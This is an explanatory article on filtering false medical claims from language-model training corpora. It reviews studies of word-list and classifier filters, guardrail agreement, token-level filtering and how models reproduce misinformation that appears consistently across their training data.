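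The final selection favours science and software over many other topics. It also uses a classifier that sorts pages into 24 topics, including health. Of the pages the classifier labels as health, 82% are about health (its precision), and it finds 82% of all health pages (its recall). Neither figure measures whether the pages are correct.

Within each topic, the developers divided the pages into 20 levels by quality score and chose how often to use each level. The bracelet article would therefore only have to score better than other health pages, many of which are clumsy advertisements.

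### Useful text that word lists remove

Some developers also remove pages that contain certain words. The best-known case is C4, which Google researchers built from an April 2019 web crawl. They deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, which included "sex". The list originally kept such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the word-list filter. The filter cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained. Part of this difference probably arises because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

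The team then grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. The filter would remove a leaflet on safe sex because of a single word but keep the bracelet article.

The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect labels come from a statistical model trained on tweets, so they may be unreliable for individual web pages, but the gap is very large. The list presumably removed patients' accounts of illness in these dialects at similar rates.

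Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists on web text, and some later developers followed this advice. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes filtering adult material by web address alone, using a list of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. It explains that word lists had removed too much legal and medical text, and that classifiers risked removing too much content from minorities.

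Filters also miss much of the material they do target. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit content in Common Crawl even after filtering. A stricter blocklist would catch more of it but would also remove more pages on contraception, breast cancer and sexual abuse.

### An audit of four filters and three guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested whether common filters agree with guardrails and with people. They ran four filters on sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. Two were word lists, Hatebase (slurs) and Shutterstock (the list of sexual terms from C4). The other two were classifiers, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT, which was built on posts from banned Reddit communities. The three guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard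 and an academic model called MD-Judge.

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Hatebase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT agreed only weakly with every guardrail. Shutterstock, the crudest filter, did best, reaching about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard but only 0.25 with Llama Guard. Among the guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard reached 0.60 with each other, but neither got above 0.34 with Llama Guard, whose categories give more weight to privacy and intellectual property.

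Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as harm. But the systems also differed on toxicity, which most of them are supposed to detect. Of the 257,210 sentences that passed all four filters, MD-Judge put 2,948, or about 1.1%, in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups. MD-Judge could be wrong about many of these, so this is not a reliable count of the toxic sentences that the filters missed.

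Human judgments suggest that filters and guardrails often flag text that should be kept. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one by weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the content flagged by filters and 91.3% of the content flagged by guardrails. By their standard, the filters' precision on this sample was 11.5%. However, the researchers chose many sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so precision on all flagged text could be considerably higher.

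The two students gave the same verdict on 85% of the sentences, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Chance agreement, calculated from these two figures, was high, at about 72%, because both students voted to keep most sentences.

Two of the examples concern health. One is an advertisement for sweets containing THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. All four filters let it through, while Llama Guard and MD-Judge classified it as unsafe and Qwen3Guard classified it as "controversial". It was one of 35 sentences that the students wanted to remove because they invited risky behaviour. The advertisement consists of brand names, flavours and doses and contains no insults or sexual terms, so nothing in it would obviously trigger the filters.

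The other example describes how to examine a wart by scraping off a little rough skin to reveal tiny blood clots. Of the four filters, only Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged this sentence. Llama Guard and MD-Judge labeled it safe, and Qwen3Guard again chose the label "controversial". One student wanted to keep the sentence because people with warts would otherwise lose useful information. The students' most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information like this, which they cited for 76 sentences.

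Dolma's classifier alone would have removed the advice on warts from the corpus and kept the advertisement. These two examples show that a toxicity score is a poor guide to whether health text is useful, though they can't show how often this happens.

The audit's results also may not hold for medical text in general, because the team chose sentences that mention gender or regional origin. The two annotators were undergraduate interns, not clinicians, and they judged whether the sentences were harmful rather than whether they were true. All the sentences were in English, and single sentences give less context than the whole pages that developers often filter. The flagged and unflagged sentences add up to 329,869, but the paper gives 308,308 for the combined set.

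Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Shutterstock's list flagged 77% of those that mention transgender people and 49% of those that mention cisgender people. A developer who used this list could lose much of the text on transgender health care.

### Searching a corpus that nobody can read

Modern corpora are too large for people to check by reading them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) selected the training text for Olmo 3 from *Dolma 3 Pool*, which contains over 9 trillion tokens. Assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading full time would need more than 200,000 years to finish it.

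Researchers have therefore usually studied samples. Altemir Marinas and colleagues report that Luccioni and Viviano examined about 1% of the files in Common Crawl because their hardware was limited. A sample can show roughly how common pornography is, but it can easily miss a rare medical claim.

An index makes the whole corpus searchable. Like the index of a book, it lists the documents in which each word appears and the word's position in them. Altemir Marinas and colleagues built such indexes for 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web text, part of the training data for a Swiss language model. Indexing the German part alone took nearly eight hours of computing. Finding an exact phrase in German then took less than a tenth of a second on average. Searches that allow for spelling errors took about 3.5 seconds, although their report's summary gives two seconds as the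 maximum for all searches.

The speed makes new checks practical. Before training, a developer could search for hundreds of known medical myths and look at the pages that contain them. Outside researchers could do the same with a public index and report what they find. Altemir Marinas and colleagues tried this on a small scale, searching three of the 95 parts of FineWeb-Edu's larger version for misinformation phrases that ChatGPT had written.

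In their results for "vaccines cause autism", the top five exact matches were the page about Japanese data, two reports on court cases, a list of questions and a page that answered "No". Their relevance scores were almost the same, from 22.7 to 23.4. The scoring formula uses how often the words occur, how rare they are and how long the page is, so it can't separate a page that endorses the claim from one that rejects it. A person or a model still has to label the results, and *Diagnosing our datasets* used GPT-4o for this.

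Other languages add further difficulties. The German, French and Italian searches covered insults and slurs, not medical myths. To find myths in those languages, researchers would need lists of the phrases that people actually use, which may not be translations of the English ones. Developers also have less text to spare. The Swiss German part of the corpus was only 113 megabytes, compared with 634 gigabytes for German. *KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean model, argues that the choice of how strictly to filter matters more in Korean than in English because there is much less text. A developer who kept only one page in 80 might have too little left.

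A related tool, OlmoTrace, searches the training data for passages that match what an Olmo model has just written and displays the documents within moments (Ai2, 2025). A clinician who received a strange answer about magnetic bracelets could see whether the same wording appears in the corpus. However, the tool would not match a false claim that the model had repeated in new words.

Such checks also require access to the training text. Penedo and colleagues point out that even the developers of downloadable models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral did not release it.

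## Why false medical claims are harder to filter than medical topics

A corpus filter can remove most of a subject from a model's knowledge. The best evidence comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, in which Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from a training corpus and found that the resulting models had very little medical knowledge. They wanted a way to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, out of models, and they used medicine as a harmless stand-in. The developer of a clinical model has a harder task, because the filter must remove false medical text and keep the rest.

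### Removing medicine from a corpus

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. They used a classifier to mark the medical text, then compared three ways of withholding it from the models.

Document filtering deletes every page that the classifier labels as medical. Token filtering works on individual words and phrases, so an article about greenhouses that mentions salmonella might lose only the passage about the disease. One version, loss masking, lets the model read medical tokens as context but excludes them from the training loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. The other version, token removal, also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never reads it.

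Token filtering removes less non-medical text than document filtering. The document classifier labelled 18% of pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were about medicine. Token filtering also misses less medical text, because about 77% of all pages contained at least one medical token, many of which the document classifier did not label as medical.

Rathi and Radford expressed the effect as a compute slowdown:

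compute slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

With token removal, the slowdown for the largest model was more than 7,000-fold, meaning that an unfiltered model would have matched its performance on medical articles after less than 1/7,000 of the training. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. The slowdown grew with model size, so filtering worked better for larger models. However, the slowdown is based on how well a model predicts medical text and doesn't measure how often its answers are wrong.

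The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA from India and MedQA-USMLE from the United States. Their scores in other subjects hardly changed, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering. The removal was also hard to undo. To match the unfiltered model, the largest model with token removal needed 13 times as much extra medical text as one treated with RMU, a leading method for erasing knowledge after training.

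The filtered models still answered medical questions, but badly. A model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism in adults. A model trained with document filtering distinguished colds from COVID-19 by temperature, with colds occurring below 4 °C. These invented errors show what can happen when a filter deletes too much sound medical text.

The classifier behind these results disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold so that the classifier flagged more text. This caught nearly all the medical text along with a lot of other text. Large enough models could still learn the other subjects from what remained, but they performed somewhat worse. Token classifiers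 trained on labels for whole documents worked almost as well as those trained on labels for single tokens.

Developers who want a model without medical knowledge can reasonably err on the side of deleting too much text, but doing so for a clinical model would remove the medical content it is meant to learn.

### Recognising a topic and recognising an error

Rathi and Radford counted text as medical if it dealt with symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, medical devices or human physiology, among other things. They left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. The definition doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so an article claiming that magnetic bracelets relieve arthritis and a rheumatologist's rebuttal both count as medical.

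A classifier can usually identify a page's topic from its vocabulary alone. Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet*, describe a simple one that adds up a weight for each word. They trained it on 60,000 texts, half of them medical. Its AUC, the probability that a random medical text scores higher than a random non-medical one, was about 0.95. It sorted 627 billion tokens in less than a day on eight processors and found about 25 billion tokens of medical text.

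Felipe and colleagues then had Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, score the medical text for relevance, factual precision and safety. This took 27 days on eight processors, more than 600 times as long per token. A large developer could afford that, but it is less clear how accurate the precision scores are. Three clinicians checked the model's relevance and safety scores on 60 texts, but not its precision scores, because Felipe and colleagues considered precision too difficult to judge consistently without reference material. The model gave 68% of the texts full marks for precision, and we can't tell from the study how many deserved them. Felipe and colleagues warn that misinformation and outdated content may remain in the corpus.

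Different models' labels also agree less on correctness than on topic. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 23.6 billion web documents labelled by topic, type of page and "technical correctness", among other things. To choose a labelling model, the researchers compared three candidates with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.88 to 0.95 for broad topic but 0.51 to 0.61 for correctness.

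The small model that labelled the corpus did better on correctness, with a kappa of 0.72 to 0.75. But agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy, since models that learned the same myth from the web will label it the same way. Hojel and colleagues had six people label 1,150 documents, but only for topic, page type, depth of reasoning and educational level. Their results include no human check of the correctness labels.

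Some newer medical corpora do not test for accuracy at all. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, describe FineMed, a French corpus in which every page has a medical subfield, a score for educational quality and a density of medical terms:

density = characters in medical terms ÷ all characters

The researchers trained small models on differently filtered text and tested them on tasks such as finding the names of diseases in clinical notes. Keeping only pages with a medical-term density of at least 10% worked better than filtering by educational quality, and combining the two worked best. This makes sense for the task, because a model learns to recognise medical terms from pages that contain many of them. But filtering by density doesn't protect against false claims, since a shop could raise the density of its bracelet article by listing more diseases that the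 bracelet supposedly treats.

Huang and colleagues point out that a scientific review and a promotional post about the same supplement can share a topic label, and they rely on the educational score to separate them. They also instructed a language model to rewrite pages in denser medical language while preserving the meaning and inventing no facts. A faithful rewrite will repeat any false claim in the original page.

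### The cost of looking for rare errors

Even an accurate filter can delete many more sound documents than false ones if false ones are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a corpus contains 10 million medical documents and 1% of them, or 100,000, are false. A filter with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 90,000 false documents and miss 10,000. It would also delete 5% of the 9.9 million sound documents, or 495,000. Its precision, the share of deleted documents that are false, would be 90,000 ÷ 585,000, or about 15%.

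In general, if *p* is the share of documents that are false,

precision = recall × *p* ÷ (recall × *p* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*))

Topic filters are more precise because their *p* is larger. If 18% of pages are medical, as Rathi and Radford found with their classifier, a topic filter with the same recall and false-alarm rate has a precision of about 80%.

The developer can change the filter's threshold for flagging a document, but this only reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other. The figures in this table are also invented.

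| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | False documents left | Sound documents deleted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 50% | 0.5% | 50,000 | 49,500 | 50% |
| Cautious | 70% | 1% | 30,000 | 99,000 | 41% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 495,000 | 15% |
| Aggressive | 99% | 20% | 1,000 | 1,980,000 | 5% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the aggressive one removes another 9,000 false documents and 1,485,000 sound ones, or 165 sound documents for each false one. Yet the classifier in the table would be very good, with an AUC of about 0.97, slightly higher than that of Felipe and colleagues' topic classifier.

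At the middle threshold, the filter cuts the share of false documents from 1% to about 0.1% and removes only 5% of the corpus's sound text. Its low precision might be acceptable if that 5% were a random sample, because a model would probably learn almost as much medicine without it. But the sound documents that a filter is most likely to delete are those that resemble false ones, such as fact-checks, patients' accounts of unusual side effects and early reports of treatments that later prove effective. Deleting a few pages about a rare disease could also remove most of what the corpus contains on it, and the model might then invent answers, as Rathi and Radford's filtered models did.

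People could review the flagged documents and restore the sound ones. At two minutes each, 585,000 documents would take 19,500 hours, or about ten people working for a year. A large company could afford that, but real corpora are bigger. Hojel and colleagues' medical selection contains 235 million documents, and at the same rates the review would take more than 200 people working for a year. Two minutes is also very little time to check a page of medical claims.

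### Why labels for truth are hard to get

Before a classifier can learn to find false documents, someone has to decide which documents are false, and often they can't tell from the page alone. A page that gives the wrong dose of a drug can look exactly like one that gives the right dose. The reviewer needs a reference work to tell them apart, which is why Felipe and colleagues left factual precision out of their clinicians' review.

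Reviewers also disagree. Hojel and colleagues' six annotators reached an average kappa of only 0.38 to 0.54, even on labels such as page type and educational level. Medical experts may also lack the evidence to settle a question. In 2011, for example, a Cochrane review found too little evidence on long-term antibiotics for repeated urinary infections in children, so a page recommending them could not be clearly labelled true or false.

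Labels also go out of date. A filter trained in early 2024 on the 2015 hepatitis B guideline might have deleted pages a few months later that correctly gave the new, lower treatment threshold. To prevent this, the developer would need to date every label and retrain the filter whenever important guidelines changed.

Many documents mix true and false claims. A page on arthritis might give good advice about exercise and then recommend a magnetic bracelet. Deleting the page to remove the myth would also remove the good advice. Token filtering could in principle remove only the sentence about the bracelet. Rathi and Radford derived their token labels from about 600 features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model, that respond to medical content. To filter falsehoods in the same way, a developer would need features that respond to false medical statements but not to true ones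 about the same subject. Some sentences also can't be labelled without their context. "Take two tablets every four hours" may be safe or dangerous, depending on the drug named three paragraphs earlier.

Pages that debunk a myth usually quote it, so a classifier can't rely on the myth's wording to identify pages that promote it. Phrases such as "there is no evidence that" help identify debunkings, but they also appear in conspiracy theories about safe drugs.

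Rathi and Radford point out that some text can improve a model's medical abilities without containing medical knowledge, so a classifier that screens each document for that knowledge will miss it. Text that encourages false medical answers might escape a filter in the same way.

### How well models verify health claims

A developer who wants to filter for truth would probably use a language model to check the claims. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, tested how well seven models do this, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and several small downloadable ones. Each model judged every claim three times, and its majority answer counted.

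One test used 1,975 nutrition and health claims that regulators in Britain or the European Union had authorised for use on food products. GPT-4o mini translated the claims so that the test covered 21 languages. Average accuracy was about 97% in English and 98% in Portuguese, but about 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. Accuracy was generally lower in languages whose grammar is less similar to that of English. Some of the errors may come from the translations, although translating the claims back into English gave sentences very similar to the originals.

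All of these claims were authorised, so a model that answered "supported" every time would have scored 100%. The test therefore measures false alarms, not the ability to catch false claims. A filter based on these models would wrongly flag about 3% of such claims in English and 11% in Persian. If each document in the invented corpus contained one claim, the filter would delete about 320,000 sound documents in English and 1.1 million in Persian. Languages with less available text would tend to lose a larger share of it.

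To test how well models detect false claims, Garg and Fetzer used PUBHEALTH, a collection of mostly American health claims that journalists had checked. They kept the 9,088 claims rated simply true or false. The best models were wrong on about 28% of these and the worst, Phi-4, on about 44%. By their figures for the original collection, about 63% of its plainly true or false claims are true, so answering "true" every time would be wrong roughly 37% of the time, less often than Phi-4. This test was separate from the one in 21 languages, so the study doesn't show how well models detect false health claims outside English.

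The models did best on claims about COVID-19 and on those from Fox News and the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They did worst on general health topics and on abstracts from *Nature*'s website. Garg and Fetzer suggest, but do not test, several reasons: news sites are common in training data, their claims are short and name a source, and developers have put special effort into COVID-19 myths. Whatever the reason, a corpus filter based on these models would handle famous myths better than obscure ones and would often delete scientific abstracts.

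PUBHEALTH is also easier than a real corpus. Garg and Fetzer discarded the claims that journalists had rated "unproven" or "mixture", more than a tenth of the collection, but a corpus filter can't skip such claims. It would also have to find the claims in long documents before checking them, whereas PUBHEALTH supplies them one at a time.

The seven models are now old, and the best current ones would probably make fewer errors. Giving the model reference works to consult should also help, but cost limits both options. Garg and Fetzer excluded the reasoning models of the time because they were too expensive for a large test, and a corpus contains far more claims than their test did. Developers therefore tend to label a sample with a strong model and train a small, cheap one to imitate it, as Hojel and colleagues did. The small model may imitate the labels well but lack the medical knowledge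 to judge claims outside the sample.

### What partial filtering can achieve

A filter doesn't have to catch every false document to be useful. If a model's answer depends on the balance of text for and against a claim, removing some of the false documents can be enough to shift it. The effect on the support ratio is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of supporting documents divided by the number of opposing ones:

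odds after filtering = odds before × share of supporting documents kept ÷ share of opposing documents kept

Dolma contains an estimated 46,000 documents that link vaccines to autism and 102,000 that reject the link, so 31% of these documents support the myth. A filter that removes 90% of the supporting documents and 5% of the rebuttals leaves 4,600 supporting documents and 96,900 rebuttals, and the share that supports the myth falls to about 5%. But if the filter mistakes rebuttals for the myth and removes 95% of them, only 5,100 rebuttals remain and the share rises to 47%. Deleting every page that mentions both vaccines and autism would remove both the myth and its rebuttals, and the model would have to answer from whatever else it had learned.

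This suggests starting with a list of well-known false claims and checking whether each matching page endorses or rejects the claim. Such a filter would miss most medical falsehoods but could have high precision for the claims on its list. It would help most with claims like the one about magnets, which have few supporting pages and few rebuttals. The benefit is uncertain because the measured correlation between support ratios and models' answers is weak.

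Developers can also choose sources instead of judging claims. Hojel and colleagues' medical filter keeps academic and reference pages and excludes advertisements, shops, news articles and personal blogs. It also requires some reasoning in the text and a correctness label of "highly correct" or better. The filter would exclude the bracelet shop's article because of the kind of page it is on, even if the correctness label were wrong.

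A model trained on this selection scored slightly higher than one trained on a general web corpus on three sets of medical questions and slightly lower on two. With an added filter for helpful explanations, the score on one set was 39%, compared with 31% for the general corpus. On questions about research abstracts, the model trained on the general corpus scored highest, at 71%, but the difference was within the margin of error. None of these question sets tests whether a model repeats popular myths, so the results can't show whether the choice of sources reduced inherited errors.

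Choosing data by source can keep wrong or outdated claims and remove useful text. Journals contain retracted papers and superseded reviews, and blogs explain many of the abbreviations that clinicians use. A developer could therefore give weak sources less weight instead of removing them, for example by using each journal article twice and each blog post once. This would lower the support ratio for claims that come mainly from blogs and shops, while keeping the words patients use there and the experiences they describe.

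### Keeping bad text and labelling it

Some researchers argue that training data should include bad text so that a model can learn to recognise and avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 and added text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, in proportions from 0% to 25%.

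As expected, models trained on more 4chan text usually produced more toxic text. When 4chan made up 10% of the training data, the toxicity score on one test rose from 41 to 50 out of 100. Li and colleagues then applied steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from patterns associated with toxicity while it generates text. Weak steering lowered the score to 36 for the model trained on C4 alone and to 16 for the model with 10% from 4chan. After steering, the two models predicted ordinary text about equally well. Training on preferred answers also worked better with the added 4chan text, giving a score of 27 compared with 39 for C4 alone, but training the models to imitate sample answers made almost no difference. The advantage under steering shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data.

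Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more examples of toxicity develops a more distinct internal representation of it, which they can suppress with less damage to the model's other abilities. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected toxic text slightly better when its training data included 4chan.

The study also compared two methods that label the text. One adds a toxicity score to each passage in the corpus, and the other adds a sentence saying whether the passage is toxic. When the model is in use, the developer starts the prompt with the label for non-toxic text. Models trained with these methods scored 22 and 19 on the same test, compared with 41 for the model trained on C4 without labels. On a second test the labels helped very little, with scores of 28 and 30 compared with 31.

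A medical version could place a note before the bracelet article stating that controlled trials do not support its claim. A wrong label would do less damage than a wrong deletion, because the document would stay in the corpus. But labelling still requires someone to identify the false claims. At the middle threshold in the invented example, 85% of the documents labelled false would be sound, and a model could learn to distrust good medicine. Labels are therefore more promising for a limited list of myths that people have already checked. Fact-checking articles already do something similar by presenting a myth with the reasons for rejecting it.

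Rathi and Radford's results seem to show the opposite. They trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal had read almost no medicine, yet it refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

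That shortcut would not work for medical myths. A model trained without the bracelet article would still have encountered the words "magnet", "bracelet" and "arthritis" on other pages, so a question about magnetic bracelets would contain nothing unfamiliar. Li and colleagues' experiment is the closer comparison in this respect. But toxic text often differs from other text in its wording, while a page with a false dose may differ from a correct one by a single digit. A model may therefore form a less clear representation of medical falsehood than of toxicity.

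## How models learn and repeat the errors that remain

A page containing a false medical claim that gets past the filters changes the probabilities a model assigns to words, just as every other page on the subject does. How often the model later repeats the claim depends on what follows similar text in the training data, how the user words the question, and how the system picks words from those probabilities.

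### Why a good predictor repeats its corpus

Suppose the words "Magnetic bracelets" have only two continuations in a corpus: "relieve arthritis" in 30% of cases and "do not relieve arthritis" in the other 70%. To keep the example simple, treat each continuation as a single token. If the model gives the myth a probability of *p*, its average loss at this point is

average loss = −0.3 log *p* − 0.7 log(1 − *p*)

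The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which requires 0.3/*p* = 0.7/(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.3. With natural logarithms, the loss there is 0.61. A model that gave the myth a probability of only 1% would be right about bracelets far more often, but its loss would be 1.39, because it would assign so little probability to the myth, which appears in 30% of the cases. Further training would raise the probability of the myth again.

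The same holds for any number of continuations. If *q* is the share of cases in which the corpus continues with a particular token and *p* is the model's probability for that token, then

average loss = sum of −*q* log *q* + sum of *q* log(*q*/*p*)

Training can't change the first sum, which depends only on the corpus. The second sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *p* equals *q* for every token and positive otherwise. The best possible predictor therefore reproduces the frequencies of its corpus in every context, whether or not the text is true. Kalai and colleagues point out that a perfect match would take a prohibitively large amount of training data, so real models only approximate these frequencies.

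The system then has to choose words. If it draws them at random according to the model's probabilities, it repeats the bracelet myth 30% of the time. Many systems use a setting called temperature, *T*, and a value below 1 favours the likelier tokens:

probability at temperature *T* = *p*^(1/*T*) ÷ (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*))

At a temperature of 0.7, this gives 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.60), or about 23%. A system that always picks the most likely answer never repeats the myth. But when the myth is in the majority, the same settings make the system repeat it more often.

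| Share of continuations that state the myth | Random sampling | Temperature 0.7 | Likeliest answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 23% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 100% |

In Dolma, about two-thirds of the sampled documents that took a position on magnet therapy for arthritis endorsed it. A model that had only been pretrained would endorse the therapy every time if its answer probabilities split the same way and it always chose the most likely answer.

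The first few tokens of an answer often determine the rest. Once a model has written "Yes", it continues with the kind of text that followed "Yes" in its training data, which nearly always defends the claim. If a model asked whether magnetic bracelets work happens to sample "Yes" first, it can therefore produce a long and confident defence of them.

Fine-tuning changes these probabilities. Kalai and colleagues cite several post-training methods that have reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers. A fine-tuned chatbot may therefore reject a myth that most of its pretraining data supports.

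### How a question changes the frequencies

A model predicts the next words from the context, which includes the user's question. In an invented example, a corpus contains 1,000 pages about magnetic bracelets and arthritis, of which 300 endorse the bracelets and 700 reject them. The heading "How do magnetic bracelets relieve arthritis?" appears on 100 of the endorsing pages and 20 of the rejecting ones. Of the 120 pages with this heading, 100 (83%) go on to explain the supposed effect.

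The general rule is easiest to write with odds, the number of endorsing pages divided by the number of rejecting ones:

odds given the wording = odds before × share of endorsing pages with the wording ÷ share of rejecting pages with the wording

Here the odds rise from 300 ÷ 700, or about 0.43, to 5. The corpus and the model are the same, but a system that always gives the most likely answer would switch from never repeating the myth to always repeating it. This plausibly explains why the general models in *Diagnosing our datasets* supported false claims about three times as often when the question was worded as if they were true. The effect can also help, because a question about what controlled trials have found would match more of the pages that reject the myth.

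The wording can have this effect only if the model retains both versions of a disputed fact. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) tested whether models do this in *Where Knowledge Collides* by further training four small models on short biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the training text included two biographies that contradicted each other on one fact, such as the person's university. Comparison models were trained on only one version.

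The researchers then followed the predictions through the models' layers, the successive steps of the calculation. In both GPT-2 XL models, uncertainty about the next token fell steadily through most layers. In the last few, it kept falling towards zero in the comparison model but rose again in the model trained on conflicting biographies, as the competing answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern. This suggests that the second version of a fact doesn't simply overwrite the first.

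Pham and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models trained on conflicting information favoured the version in formal, well-written text with few spelling mistakes. A polished article from the bracelet shop could therefore have more influence than an accurate but clumsy forum post, even though each counts as one document in the support ratio.

### Scattered errors and consistent errors

If models only matched frequencies, they would give right and wrong answers equal probability when the corpus contained both equally often. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with mathematics, where a program can check every answer. He trained models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

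In one corpus the errors were random, so the wrong solutions had no common pattern. In another, all problems of the same type contained the same mistake, as if a textbook taught one false rule. Krestnikov measured how much probability the correct solution received:

correct share = probability of the correct solution ÷ (probability of the correct solution + total probability of all possible wrong solutions)

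A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%. Earlier studies often compared the correct answer with just one wrong answer, which exaggerates the preference for truth. If ten different errors equally share half the probability, each gets 5%, and the correct answer easily beats any one of them without any real preference for it. Krestnikov's measure avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that his error generator could have produced, 12 per problem on average.

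The table shows the correct share for the four main models. The last column includes only problems whose right and wrong solutions are equally long, because models tend to assign higher probability to shorter text.

| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | One false rule, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
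| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, a modest but clear preference. That figure would have been 78% if the correct solution had been compared with only the one error in the corpus. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, no model of any size favored the correct solution.

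Small models spread some probability over answers that never appeared in training, and Krestnikov's measure counts these as wrong, so their low scores don't mean that they preferred random errors. Even when he trained models on a related corpus without errors, the correct share was only 64% for the smallest, compared with nearly 100% for the largest.

When trained on a second corpus, in which each problem usually had one solution, the model with 86 million parameters also scored 59%, and the preference for correct solutions already appeared at 12 million parameters. Models with a newer design and 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast, favoring the correct solution 54% to 57% of the time when the errors were random and 49% to 51% when they followed one false rule.

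When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the models usually favored it. They gave the false answer a higher probability in 72% of the comparisons when 60% of the text contained false solutions, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors also did less damage than the false rule to the models' own answers. The 86-million-parameter models solved 53% of the test problems after training on random errors and 36% after training on the false rule.

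Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. One correct rule covers thousands of problems, while a model has to memorise each random error separately. A consistent false rule is as compact as the correct one, so compression would favour neither. The results in the table fit this idea, but two further experiments did not support it. In one, adding more false rules made the correct answer look stronger in one-to-one comparisons, but its share of total probability fell from 48% to 39%. In the other, Krestnikov made a single false rule harder to store by giving it more constants, and the correct answer's share did not rise. Despite the paper's title, he withdrew the claim that these experiments establish compression as the cause.

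The simplest rule in the second experiment was an exception to the main result. It was one consistent false rule, yet the correct solution received about 56% of the probability at 86 million parameters. The rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference.

Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. In a further test, the wrong answer in each problem depended on one visible digit, so the larger models could learn which error to expect. The correct share then dropped to between 43% and 45%. In the one model size with detailed figures, the correct answer still received about twice as much probability as the specific wrong answer used in training. Krestnikov can't tell whether the models had shifted towards the errors or had just become less confident in the correct answer.

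### What this suggests about medical myths

The distinction between scattered and consistent errors applies to medical text, although none of Krestnikov's corpora were medical, his models were far smaller than commercial ones, and he makes no claims about models in public use.

Suppose half the pages about a drug give the correct dose of 50 mg, and the rest give ten different wrong doses because of typing errors, each on 5% of the pages. A model that matches these frequencies and always gives the most likely answer will say 50 mg. If all the faulty pages had copied the same wrong dose of 500 mg from one source, the two doses would be equally likely. A model is therefore less likely to repeat scattered errors than a shared one, even if it has no bias toward true statements. Krestnikov's results suggest that training may add a small bias of this kind.

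Medical myths are usually consistent from page to page. Hundreds of pages state that magnets relieve arthritis, and many give the same explanation, such as better blood flow. These pages don't contradict one another as typing errors do, so nothing obvious in the text would lead a model to discount the claim.

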